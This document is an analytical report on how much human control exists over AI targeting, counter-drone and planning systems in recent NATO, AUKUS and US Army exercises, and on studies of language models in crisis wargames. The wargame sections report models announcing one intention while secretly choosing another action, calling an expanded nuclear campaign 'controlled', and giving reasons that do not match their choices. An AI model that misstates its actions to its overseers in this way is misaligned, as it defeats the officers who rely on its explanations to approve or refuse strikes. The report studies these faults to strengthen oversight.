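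The third event, part of the exercise Baltic Trust, ran in Latvia from 3 to 14 August and connected the cells to NATO command systems. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *JATEC's Ukrainian experts advise NATO on countering drones* (2026) puts attendance at more than 1,000, while Euromaidan Press' *650 participants from 24 countries* (2026) puts it at 650. Ukrainian specialists adjusted the drones' flight to resemble current attacks and made sure the crews playing the enemy kept strictly to their flight plans. This made the individual flights more realistic but the opponent less so, since a real enemy would change the plan after seeing which drones got through.

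Baltic Trust is one of the few cases where the organisers said what they measured. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA, 2026) evaluated detection speed, tracking continuity and data accuracy. These are sensible measures of sensors and networks, and they bear indirectly on human control, because an operator who receives a track earlier has more time to think. But they do not measure what the operator does with the information, and the agency's announcement contains no scores.

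A smaller demonstration at Latvia's Sēlija range on 26 May produced more useful public evidence, because a journalist recorded the failures. Ruitenberg (2026), in *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses mark Europe's counter-drone journey*, reports that an interceptor from the Latvian company Eraser missed at first and succeeded later. The Kreuger 100, from Nordic Air Defence, hit, missed and hit again. Two hits in three attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 99% for the true success rate. This is still better evidence than a film of one hit, which would not show how many misses came before it.

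The clearest description of a human decision at any of the NATO events also comes from Sēlija. The Blaze, an interceptor from the Latvian company Origin Robotics, uses radar to find a target and then computer vision to approach and follow it. The machine can do nearly all the flying and tracking, but an operator decides whether to set off its fragmentation warhead.

This arrangement gives the operator a close view of the target before the decision, which a crew firing a fast missile from the ground does not have. The operator also has to decide when the view is changing fastest. If the interceptor closes on the drone at 50 metres a second and the operator can identify it from 200 metres, the operator has four seconds to decide. Longer-range cameras would allow more time, as would letting the interceptor fly alongside the drone until the operator is sure. On the day, light rain made it difficult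 to see across the range. Ruitenberg's account does not cover what the Blaze does if the video or the command link fails in those last seconds.

### FUSE and its three strands

The fourth Crucible event became part of NATO FUSE (Federated Unified Sensing and Effects), held at the Ādaži base in Latvia from 28 to 30 October 2026. FUSE closed a two-week series of experiments at Ādaži and Sēlija. Nearly 100 companies from more than 20 countries took part, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Ādažos un Sēlijā norisinās līdz šim vērienīgākais NATO jauno tehnoloģiju eksperiments* (2026). The ministry ran the series with Allied Command Transformation, the Latvian armed forces and the communications company LMT Defence.

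The organisers joined three strands of work. The digital backbone is the network that carries data between sensors, headquarters and weapons. At Ādaži it included a hydrogen-powered airship that watched the ground and relayed signals. Next Generation Targeting is decision-support software that turns the data into a shared list of targets and possible responses. Layered drone defence supplies the radars, jammers and interceptors. *Destroying 9 million drones a year* (Cazalet, 2026) quotes Lieutenant General Marcus Annibale, a senior American officer at Allied Command Transformation, calling the three "one operational chain".

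Shephard's *NATO FUSE exercise plays out real-world scenario* describes a scenario about defending the eastern border in which the chain had to cope with a drone swarm. Medical staff also worked remotely, and a ground robot evacuated a casualty. Some interceptions were physical. Cazalet photographed a thermal image of a target, a stand-in for the Iranian-designed Shahed-136 long-range attack drone, still gliding down after an interceptor had hit it. Such a glide makes it harder for an operator to judge where the wreckage will land, and a count of hits does not reflect this difficulty.

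FUSE was both a technical exercise, in which companies had to make their products work together in the field, and a sales occasion. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the head of Allied Command Transformation, insisted that it was "not a show". NATO's invitation to FUSE (2026) listed procurement authorities and investors among the intended attendees, and in it NATO promised senior visitors the operational evidence needed for decisions to adopt new equipment. Officials who buy equipment because of what they saw at FUSE should ask for the results of the trials that visitors did not see, especially those in which the software recommended the wrong target.

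NATO plans a test by the end of 2026 in which sensors in one country pass targets to weapons in another, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test*. The officer who approves the shot may never have spoken to the people who found the target. Alliance officials also envisage an "autonomous zone" along the eastern flank where only uncrewed systems would operate, according to C4ISRNet's *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around autonomous zone* (2026). Keeping NATO soldiers out of an area makes it easier to set limits on weapons there in advance, but does not by itself remove villagers, refugees or enemy soldiers who want to surrender.

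### What commanders could trace

Annibale said Next Generation Targeting gives commanders "timely, trusted, and traceable options". Traceability is the most promising of these qualities for human control, because it suggests an officer can find out where a recommendation came from. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Next Generation Targeting Helps NATO Move Faster from Information to Decision* (2026) lists traceability alongside explainability, reliability and meaningful human control as parts of responsible AI. Neither the general's remarks nor the project description specifies what the officer can look up.

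A useful record would need to contain more than the name of the sensor. Suppose the software proposes a rocket strike on a vehicle it has classified as a missile launcher. The record shows the officer a radar report from 09:10 and a drone image from 09:22. It also shows which version of the software made the classification, and that the software checked the site against a six-month-old list of schools. A villager who fled the area has told the staff that children now have lessons in a barn near the vehicle. The officer can see that the software did not take the barn into account and can refuse the strike.

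If the record contained only "drone image, 91% confidence", the officer could trace the option to its source and still miss the problem. The officer could also miss it if the record was complete but took five minutes to read and only one minute was available. A complete record would help investigators afterwards, but it would not have given the officer more control over the strike. A log by itself also does not satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which requires a person who understood the system and accepted responsibility for it.

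The project's goals could reduce the time officers have to review each target. NATO Allied Command Transformation expects the software to reduce 10,000 potential targets to a ranked list of 1,000, and says the system can shrink staffs while letting them validate more targets. If 20 officers divide a list of 1,000 and spend ten minutes on each target, they need 8 hours and 20 minutes. If the headquarters halves the staff and keeps the same deadline, they have five minutes per target. If it also halves the deadline, they have two and a half. Shorter reviews may be justified if the software has already collated the information well, but someone would have to compare how many false targets officers find in two and a half minutes with how many they find in ten.

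The project also aims to cut the time from information to decision by more than half. Whether this weakens human control depends on which steps are shortened. For example, staff might take 20 minutes to reach a decision, spending 14 copying data between incompatible systems and 6 judging the target. Better connections could cut the copying to 4 minutes and the total to 10, leaving 6 minutes for judgement. Halving both parts would also bring the total to 10 minutes, but would leave only 3 for judgement. An evaluation that reported the two times separately would show, with little extra work, whether the time for judgement had been cut.

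Another difficulty is the plan to give the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and "legal thresholds" to what Allied Command Transformation calls an "automated targeting system". Software can apply a rule against strikes within 500 metres of a hospital if its map is right, but it cannot apply proportionality in the same way, because the law sets no number at which civilian harm becomes excessive. An official who enters such a number makes a legal judgement about every target on the list before knowing anything about them. The officer who later approves a strike needs to know that the number is someone's estimate, and needs the authority to apply a stricter one. The project description rightly says that human judgment remains "the ultimate authority", but it does not say whether the officer would see the threshold.

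### AUKUS and models that change in flight

Australia, Britain and the United States have gone further in sharing software under AUKUS, their security partnership. In April 2023 they flew a joint group of drones at Upavon in Wiltshire, England, to detect and track military vehicles. More than 70 people took part. The drones included British Ghosts and Australian CT220s. The vehicles on the ground included a Challenger 2 tank, Warrior armoured vehicles, a hired Abbot self-propelled gun and an OT-90, an armoured carrier from the former Eastern bloc.

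The British government announced two firsts from the trial: the teams retrained AI models while the aircraft were flying, and the three countries exchanged models. The drones looked for targets but did not attack them, so operators had no strikes to approve.

An image-recognition model consists of a large set of numbers that engineers adjust until it labels example pictures correctly. To retrain it, they add new examples and adjust the numbers again. If a drone keeps labelling the Abbot gun as a tank, people on the ground can collect images of the gun from the drone's video, label them correctly, train a new version and send it to the drone by radio. The drone then continues its search with software that has changed since take-off.

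Updating a drone's model during a flight is very useful in war. An enemy may defeat last month's model by welding metal cages over its tanks, and a force that can respond within one flight has an advantage over one that needs a month. An update may also prevent mistakes, for example if the drone has been confusing ambulances with armoured carriers.

Correcting one error in a model may introduce another. In one form of this problem, called "catastrophic forgetting", a model learns new examples and loses some of its ability to recognise old ones. A drone that has just learnt to recognise the Abbot gun, for example, may have become worse at telling a tank from a tractor, and its operators will not notice until it encounters a tractor. A speaker at the NATO ACT conference in 2024 listed catastrophic forgetting among the obstacles to military AI, along with gaps in certification.

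Engineers can guard against some of this without landing the aircraft. Before sending the new version, they can test it on several thousand stored pictures of tractors, buses and tanks and reject it if it does worse than the old one. The test takes a computer minutes. It is much less reliable for the object that prompted the change, because the only available pictures may be the few dozen used in the retraining. A cautious commander could let the new version search immediately but require a person to confirm any target it identifies until more tests are complete.

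Retraining an armed system during a flight leaves little time for the tests and legal review that a software change requires. Reviewers could approve the update process instead of each update, limiting what may change and requiring every new version to pass a standard test. This seems workable for small corrections, but it would be hard to defend if an update added a new class of target, such as a type of lorry that civilians also drive.

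Exchanging models raises a different question of responsibility. If a British drone uses an Australian model that American engineers retrained that morning, the British operator needs to know which version is running, what images it was trained on and which errors it tends to make. The last country to change the model is best placed to supply this information. Without it, the operator is relying on allies' assurances, which may be reasonable with close allies but should be a deliberate choice.

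Later trials added hostile conditions and links to weapons. In late 2023 the partners exposed British and American robotic vehicles in South Australia to electronic attack, lasers and interference with satellite navigation. In 2024 they brought their AI-equipped aircraft to an American exercise in California to help find and strike ground targets, with a human operator in the loop.

### Project Convergence and the 20-second shot

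Project Convergence, the US Army's main series of experiments in connecting sensors to weapons, began in 2020 at Yuma, Arizona. Satellites and aircraft located targets, and a program called FIRESTORM recommended which weapon should attack each one. Officials reported that the time from detecting a target to engaging it had fallen from 20 minutes to 20 seconds.

The other American services joined in 2021, and British and Australian troops took part in California in 2022. By 2025, Canadian, French, Japanese and New Zealand forces had also participated. Allied involvement made the experiments more realistic, because a coalition has to move target data between networks with different security rules and between officers under different national orders.

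Army officials described FIRESTORM as a program that makes recommendations for people to approve, which would put a human in the loop. But the 20 seconds have to cover the transmission of the data, the choice of weapon and the approval, so the person has at most 20 seconds to decide. This is more troubling than NATO's goal of cutting the time by half. In the earlier example of the 20-minute decision, better connections can save 10 minutes and still leave 6 for human judgement. A 20-second process has no room for those 6 minutes, however good the connections are.

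The 20-second figure is less alarming if people verified the target beforehand. A staff that has watched an enemy battery for an hour may need only seconds to approve a shot when the battery opens fire. Approval also takes little thought on a desert range, where an old tank hull in the target area is certainly a target. The figure is therefore a useful measure of the network's speed at Yuma, but it gives little indication of how long an officer would need to approve a shot near a town.

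### The control arrangements compared

The following table sets out what is known about control in each exercise.

| Exercise | Who could approve or abort | Loss of link | Live weapons | Results made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Messenger and REPMUS 2025 | Not published | Not published | Simulated mass attack | Attendance and lists of demonstrations |
| REPMUS 2026 | Not published | Not published | Mock attack on the frigate; one drone elsewhere released a munition of unknown type | Attendance and the number of linked control systems |
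| Crucible events, April to August 2026 | Not published | Real jamming in Finland; the weapons' response not published | Weapons and jammers used against target drones in Romania | Attendance, and the list of measures at Baltic Trust without scores |
| Sēlija demonstration, May 2026 | An operator decided whether to detonate the Blaze's warhead | Not published | Yes | Individual hits and misses, from a journalist |
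| FUSE, October 2026 | Human judgment as final authority in principle; procedure not published | Not published | At least one physical interception | Descriptions of the scenario and equipment |
| AUKUS trials, 2023–2024 | No attacks to approve in Wiltshire; operator in the loop in California | Electronic attack on vehicles in Australia | None in Wiltshire | Retraining in flight and exchange of models |
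| Project Convergence, from 2020 | A person approved the software's recommendations | Varied between experiments | Yes, in some experiments | Time from detection to engagement |

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some of this secret. An enemy who knew what a boat does when it loses its link would know whether to jam the link. The same reason does not apply to everything in the second column. An enemy would learn very little from knowing that an operator approved each shot, or how many recommendations the operators rejected.

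### The safety officer and the commander

Every live exercise has at least one person who can stop a weapon but would not be present in war, the range safety officer. This officer makes sure that nothing on the range injures people or damages property outside the planned danger area. Before a flight, the safety staff calculate how far the weapon or its debris could travel if it failed, clear people out of that area and close the airspace. During the flight, the officer watches the weapon's position, usually on a display separate from the operator's, and can order a halt regardless of how the attack is going.

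Engineers often fit larger missiles and drones with a flight termination system, a separate receiver that can cut the engine or destroy the vehicle. They can set it to act automatically if it loses its signal. The system gives excellent protection on a range, but developers usually leave it out of the version they field because an enemy who could imitate or block the signal might bring the weapon down.

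A wartime commander also has to make judgements that the safety officer does not: whether the vehicle below is a launcher, whether a family has returned to the farmhouse, and whether destroying the launcher justifies the risk to them. The safety officer judges whether the munition will stay inside the range boundary. Every vehicle inside that boundary is empty, so a munition can dive at the wrong one and still pass the safety officer's test.

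Stopping a weapon also has different consequences in an exercise than in war. If a safety officer halts ten flights and nine would have been harmless, the exercise loses an afternoon, but a commander who breaks off nine good attacks may leave rocket launchers free to fire at the brigade. Commanders in war will therefore hesitate longer than safety officers do, so an exercise in which people stop weapons readily does not show how often they would do so in battle.

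Safety staff can fail too. According to Riberio's slides on REPMUS 24, some of the personnel in exercise control and air safety were quite inexperienced and had neither a picture of the airspace nor robust communications, and radio frequencies were poorly planned. Safety staff need training, information and a working link, just as operators do. Adding a second person with a stop button gives less protection than it seems to if both people depend on the same crowded frequencies.

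Organisers can measure the operator's performance in an exercise by leaving the operator time to act before the safety officer has to step in. Suppose a deliberate navigation fault makes a munition flying at 40 metres a second drift towards the edge of the range. The fault becomes visible 1,200 metres from the boundary, and the safety officer has to act by the time 400 metres are left. The operator therefore has 800 metres, or 20 seconds, to notice the fault and send the stop command. If the operator does so after 12 seconds, the margin is 8 seconds. If the safety officer has to step in, the organisers should record the flight as a failure of the operator's control, even though nobody is hurt.

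## Headquarters exercises and wargames with AI

In a headquarters exercise, controllers decide what happens. They tell the staff that missiles have hit a bridge or that enemy ships have left port, and the staff plan a response as they would in war. Because nothing flies, the exercise needs no range safety officer. NATO now uses the same AI platform, the Maven Smart System, to help controllers write events and choose the enemy's moves and to help the staff decide how to respond.

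### From sensor data to a recommended action

Palantir makes Maven, which grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017. NATO bought its own version in March 2025, and Janes quotes an announcement that it would improve targeting and planning and speed up decisions. A small team called Task Force Maven runs the programme from SHAPE, the headquarters in Belgium that commands NATO's operations.

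Maven connects databases that used to be separate and combines their data into a shared picture. Task Force Maven connected 15 systems to it in less than a year, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). Applications built on the platform use AI models to sort reports, draft plans or recommend a move, and NATO staff write some of these applications. The platform can run models from different suppliers, including Mistral of France and Meta of the United States, according to NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026).

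Tags on data give people some control in advance. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's chief of AI, gives an example in SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. If a country shares an image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting, a tag keeps the image out of the targeting applications, so an officer cannot use it for targeting by mistake. This is better than a written warning, provided the tag also passes to anything people or software derive from the image. If a language model turns the image into the sentence "two launchers at the quarry" and the sentence carries no tag, the restriction is lost.

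NATO's public descriptions of Maven do not list the steps that need a person's approval. Lubecke told SIGNAL Media that machines must exchange data directly and "the human can only get involved when they have to", while keeping enough agency to change a fight that is going badly. He was describing where warfare is heading rather than a rule for the present system, but this arrangement is closer to a human on the loop than a human in the loop. A useful list of approval steps for Maven might, for instance, let software put a ship on the map unaided but require a named officer to nominate that ship as a target.

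Maven first appeared in Steadfast Deterrence 2025, an exercise that involved nearly 5,000 people, according to the U.S. Army's *NATO wraps up landmark deterrence exercise* (2025). Colonel Arnel David, who directs the task force, said that the first real test would come later that year in another exercise, Steadfast Duel (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System*, 2025). The system reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026 (Rozouvan, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, 2026), which means that it met the requirements of NATO's operational command and may run on classified networks. This status does not show that staffs make better decisions with the system. David says NATO controls every software update. Because updates can change the model, an exercise may test a different version from the one staffs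 use months later.

### AI agents in Winter Storm 2030

In November 2026, David's team brought commanders, companies and academics to Oxford Brookes University in England for Winter Storm 2030, a wargame about Russian aggression in the High North. The companies connected AI agents to Maven. These programs use an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, such as reading an order, looking up the units it mentions and drafting instructions for them. The work described in Forces News' *Nato wargame trains army of AI agents to counter Russian aggression* was mostly connecting agents to data and telling them what to do, although the title suggests that the models were learning from the game.

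One agent recommended where to put an AWACS, a large radar aircraft that scans the sky for hundreds of kilometres. It advised keeping the aircraft away from a Russian bomber and a destroyer, and moving it higher and further back, under the protection of a British warship. An officer can check such advice quickly if the positions on the map are right. If the destroyer's position is two hours old, the reasoning will look just as sound, but the aircraft may be in range of the ship's missiles.

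Captain Justin Cobb, a naval officer who took part, gave an agent a detailed prompt and received a six-page warning order 45 seconds later. A warning order tells units about a coming operation so that they can prepare. Cobb told Forces News that the formatting and language alone would have taken him two days, but nobody tested his estimate by timing another officer writing the same order by hand. The 45 seconds cover only the drafting. At 400 words a page and 240 words a minute, Cobb would need ten minutes to read the order once, and longer to check its units, times and places against the plan. The agent would still save him a lot of time if his estimate is right, and he hopes the tools will leave people free to think.

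A chain of agents is harder to check. David described a workflow that engineers built overnight, in which AI read one order, generated further orders from it, passed them to simulated units and began to write reports on the results. Suppose such a chain has five steps and each one preserves the commander's meaning 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, about one order in ten will end up meaning something else. An officer who reads only the final report may still find it clear and consistent, because every later step built on the same early mistake. Careful human checking is therefore most useful at the first derived order, where a correction reaches everything that follows.

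Some officers are reluctant to use the system at all. In Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, David says that generals and admirals support it but that many of his own peers prefer to "stick with the PowerPoint", an attitude he calls dangerous. He may well be right that much of this is habit, but officers of that rank do much of a headquarters' checking, and some of them may have seen the software make mistakes. If a headquarters recorded why officers refused the software's advice, it could distinguish habit from concerns based on those mistakes.

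That month, Crossed Swords, a cyber exercise that NATO's cyber defence centre runs in Tallinn, also introduced agents into training for offensive operations, according to *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026). *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO operators built and deployed agents in a November exercise with help from OpenAI. Unlike a planning agent, which produces a draft for an officer, an agent with network access can run commands itself, so human control depends largely on deciding beforehand which commands it may run without approval.

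### Writing the script and playing the enemy

The Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, directs NATO's largest headquarters exercises. Its planners prepare a long list of events, such as a cyberattack on a port, a rumour of refugees or a missing patrol, and release them to the staff one by one during the exercise as "injects". Writing the list takes experienced people a lot of time. In January 2026, the centre took over a project to bring AI into this work. Lieutenant Colonel Jered, one of its officers, expected automated scripting to substantially reduce the burden on staff (NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *Joint Warfare Centre Advances AI in NATO Training and Exercises* (2026)).

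NATO Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026) describes two tools inside Maven. One generates a first storyline with a set of injects, which planners then edit and reuse. The other helps the officers playing the enemy keep up with the staff under test by suggesting credible replies that fit the enemy's overall plan. In a smaller trial during another exercise, Loyal Leda 2026, a team gave an agent the reference documents and had it help to generate events during the unscripted phase.

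The centre tested automated scripting and enemy replies in Steadfast Deterrence 2026, which ran from 5 to 13 May, according to NATO Rapid Deployable Corps - Italy (2026). Nearly 550 people at the centre used Maven to deliver the exercise, and the participating headquarters used it for their own decisions (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, *Exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 Concludes*, 2026).

| Task given to AI | Who checks the output | Reported gain | Basis for the claim |
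|---|---|---|---|
| Writing exercise events | Planners edit and approve them | Less work for planners | Officers' expectations; a comparison is planned |
| Proposing the enemy's moves | Exercise staff review and approve them | Faster replies | The organisers' description; a comparison is planned |
| Drafting a warning order | No procedure published | Six pages in 45 seconds, saving two days | One officer's estimate |
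| Placing a radar aircraft | No procedure published | None | None |
| Deriving orders from other orders | No procedure published | A new workflow built overnight | The task force director's account |

NATO Allied Command Transformation lists possible measures for the planned comparison of the old and new ways of working: the time needed to write events, the number of versions planners can produce, the delay before the enemy responds, the controllers' workload and how much material they can reuse. All five concern speed or output. Experts will also judge whether events are relevant and the enemy's moves credible. The list does not include how often the reviewers find mistakes in what the software produces, although a count of rejected and rewritten events would be easy to keep.

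### One model in three roles

The organisers respond to worries about control by saying that people remain in charge of the exercise's design. Planners choose the aims and can rewrite any event or reject any enemy move. This is a substantial safeguard against a single absurd event, such as a tank battalion crossing the Baltic overnight, but a weaker one against a fault that shows only across many events.

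Suppose the same language model advises the staff and proposes the enemy's moves. The enemy can attack in the north, the centre or the south, and in this scenario the model chooses these routes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time respectively. The adviser predicts the north each time and is right in six games out of ten. Against a human enemy who chose each route equally often, it would be right in about three. The staff would trust the adviser too much, having seen it perform with nearly twice the accuracy it would have against that human enemy. A controller who approved the moves one at a time would have no reason to object, since an attack in the north is credible.

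In such an exercise, an officer who correctly doubted the adviser could also look foolish. She might expect an attack in the south because a real opponent would see that the defenders had left it open, and then see the simulated enemy attack in the north again. If the evaluators score her against what happened in the exercise, they will teach her to doubt the adviser less.

To avoid this, the controllers could use a different model for the enemy, since Maven can run models from several suppliers, although models trained on similar text may behave similarly. The officers playing the enemy could write down their own move before they see the software's proposal. Because the controllers own the script, they could also test the staff's oversight directly. They might give the adviser a false position for the destroyer, wait for it to recommend a dangerous place for the radar aircraft, and record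 whether anybody notices. Software that writes events makes such tests quick to prepare.

Human planners also have habits, and a script that officers wrote a year earlier can be very predictable. In *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, Garinet and Murphy (2026) argue that AI can give young officers opponents who change and adapt, if schools also provide clear doctrine, trained instructors and continuing evaluation. Wargame specialists are more wary. In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025) urge caution about adding such technology to a tool that already works. Researchers have started to measure how varied or realistic AI opponents are, using games about international crises.

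### The first comparisons with human players

The early games gave conflicting impressions of language models. In December 2023, researchers at George Mason University had a human team and an AI system each play the American National Security Council in a crisis over Taiwan, with people playing China. The humans kept escalating, while the AI played defensively (National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024)). In a study Rivera and colleagues published soon afterwards, five models each played eight nations in a simulation over 14 days, choosing from 27 actions. All five were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, according to the summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025).

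Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison in *Human vs. Machine*. They divided 214 people with military, government, intelligence or academic backgrounds into 48 teams. Each team advised the American president on a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan and set the rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, the weapon misfired and killed Chinese crew members, and the team had to plan a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played the same game in separate simulations, 80 for each configuration.

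The game offered 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose actions about as often as the human teams did for 16 of them, GPT-4 for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, though they were also more inclined to hold fire until fired upon. Their choices did not change significantly when the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, which is a serious defect in software meant to play a particular enemy general.

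Lamparth and colleagues told some teams of human experts that the weapon was accurate and others that it was not, and varied how well its crew had been trained. Neither difference had a detectable effect on the experts' decisions, though with about 12 teams for each combination, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The result still matters for oversight, because people who set the rules for an autonomous weapon should care a great deal whether it works and whether its crew understands it.

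### Newer models under pressure

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games totalling 329 turns, with no human players. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

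GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it was cautious, lost all four of its matches against other models and used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games. With a deadline, it won six of eight matches and used nuclear weapons in every game. The number of matches is small, and if deadlines had no effect on its chances of winning, a difference at least this large would still arise about 6% of the time. Payne also notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. But nuclear use rose along with wins, and a test without deadlines would have made the model look safe.

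None of the three models ever chose any of the eight available actions that gave something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender, even when they were losing badly. A model that never concedes would be a poor choice to play the enemy in an exercise for a staff that needs to learn how to end a crisis.

A model's explanation could also be much milder than its choice. In one game, GPT-5.2 ordered an expanded nuclear campaign and called it "controlled". The simulation's random accidents then escalated the campaign to all-out war, which the model had not chosen, but its order was already extreme. An officer who skimmed the explanation without reading the list of targets could approve something very different from what it suggested.

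*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch between the reasons models gave and the actions they chose. The researchers gave six models the briefings and menus of actions that groups of American MBA students had used in four crisis simulations, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire. The models justified their decisions mainly by citing stability and cooperation, and seldom reasoned like an adversary. Yet all six chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first.

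In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students in 25% to 54% of cases. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Each menu had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time, and the second-round agreement was hardly better than chance. This may be partly because the models lacked the information that changed the students' minds. The students discussed the first-round results before choosing again, but each model had to give its choices for both rounds in a single answer.

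### Asking the same question again

The largest of the 2026 studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used short written scenarios rather than a game. There were 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them on escalation, and each had versions with different real countries as the decision-maker. Eight models answered each version five times, with the options in a new random order each time, which produced about 380,000 answers.

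In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea. Sentences that stressed the threat to the state's survival and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response made three models choose the nuclear options more often. There are no correct answers to compare these figures with, and some differences between countries may be sensible, since a model advising North Korea perhaps should behave differently from one advising France.

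The more useful finding for a headquarters is that the answers often changed from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. In one example from Jensen and colleagues, Meta's model Llama recommended threatening conventional force four times and using it once. In that case, a staff officer who asked once would have a one-in-five chance of receiving the recommendation to attack, with a tidy rationale and no sign that the other four answers were different.

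The language of the question can also affect a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models made the last move in a contest in which only their side had nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. NATO's staffs come from 32 countries, and officers who prompt the same model in different languages might get different advice.

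### What transfers to a real headquarters

SHAPE cannot infer from these studies how often its own software would recommend escalation. The researchers gave general-purpose models a short text and a menu of options, whereas Maven supplies live data and its builders can restrict what an application may propose. Some of the suppliers overlap, since Solopova and colleagues tested a Mistral model and Jensen and colleagues tested one from Meta, but the versions and instructions may differ. The human players were also poor stand-ins for commanders, since an MBA student risks nothing by imposing sanctions in a classroom and even Lamparth's experts knew that no sailors would die.

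The faults are easier to carry over than the rates, because a headquarters can check its own system for each one. It could give the agent that places the radar aircraft the same problem five times, which at 45 seconds a run would take less than four minutes, and show the officer every answer instead of one. It could repeat the test in French, with a deadline, and with the countries' names swapped. If the advice changes when nothing relevant has changed, the officer knows to treat it as one suggestion among several. Consistent advice can still be wrong. Five identical answers may all rely on the same outdated position for the destroyer, so a few officers also need to solve the problem without the software.

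All of these studies also had the models decide alone, whereas in a NATO headquarters an officer is supposed to read a model's recommendation and accept or refuse it. A fairly good model whose advice officers have stopped checking may do more harm than an unstable one whose bad advice they catch. An exercise could measure how well officers catch bad advice by giving similar staff teams sound advice, faulty advice or none, and counting the faulty recommendations each team carries out.

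## What controlled experiments show about human supervisors

Psychologists and engineers have run controlled experiments on human supervision of machines for years. Some experiments measure how often people follow sound or faulty advice from a machine. Others measure how many drones one person can supervise. Most use short tasks and volunteers, which makes them much easier to repeat than a military exercise, but few of the participants have experience defending an air base.

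In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, a study from Mary Cummings's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues asked participants to act as planners, matching missiles to missions with the help of software. The researchers changed the timing requirements towards the end of the task. They hypothesised that people who are short of time rely more on automation to cope with the extra work. If that is right, operators would check the software least during the largest attacks.

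### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds to look. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its answer was correct.

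Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn gave each person a score based on their familiarity with AI, knowledge of it and practical experience. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest score, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the highest. This suggests that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and more knowledge corrects it. However, Horowitz and Kahn did not assign participants to learn about AI, so the results do not show that training operators would have the same effect. The estimate for the highest scores also rests on few people, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

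In the harder rounds, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice. This fits the time-pressure hypothesis, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the shorter time may not be the cause. Participants were about one percentage point less likely to switch for each extra correct answer they gave in practice.

Switching measures reliance, and only some of it is automation bias, because a participant who changes a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. The participants also had little reason to trust themselves, as they averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, little better than guessing. A trained air-defence operator would start with much better judgement and have more reason to trust it.

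### The same test at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all rounds, including those where the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. When only rounds with wrong advice are counted, the estimates are about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI.

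Kahn and colleagues think military education probably contributes to the difference, but they do not claim to have proved it. The cadets were volunteers from one country who took the test three years after the public did. They were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%. The statistical analysis adjusts for practice scores, but it cannot adjust for every other difference between cadets and students of the same age. Comparing the same cadets before and after a course on AI would give more convincing evidence.

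The cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still under test (4.6%). The description made almost no difference to the public (11.7% and 11.4%). A commander would want operators to respond as the cadets did, as long as the description is accurate. In this experiment it was not, because the researchers had made both advisers wrong equally often.

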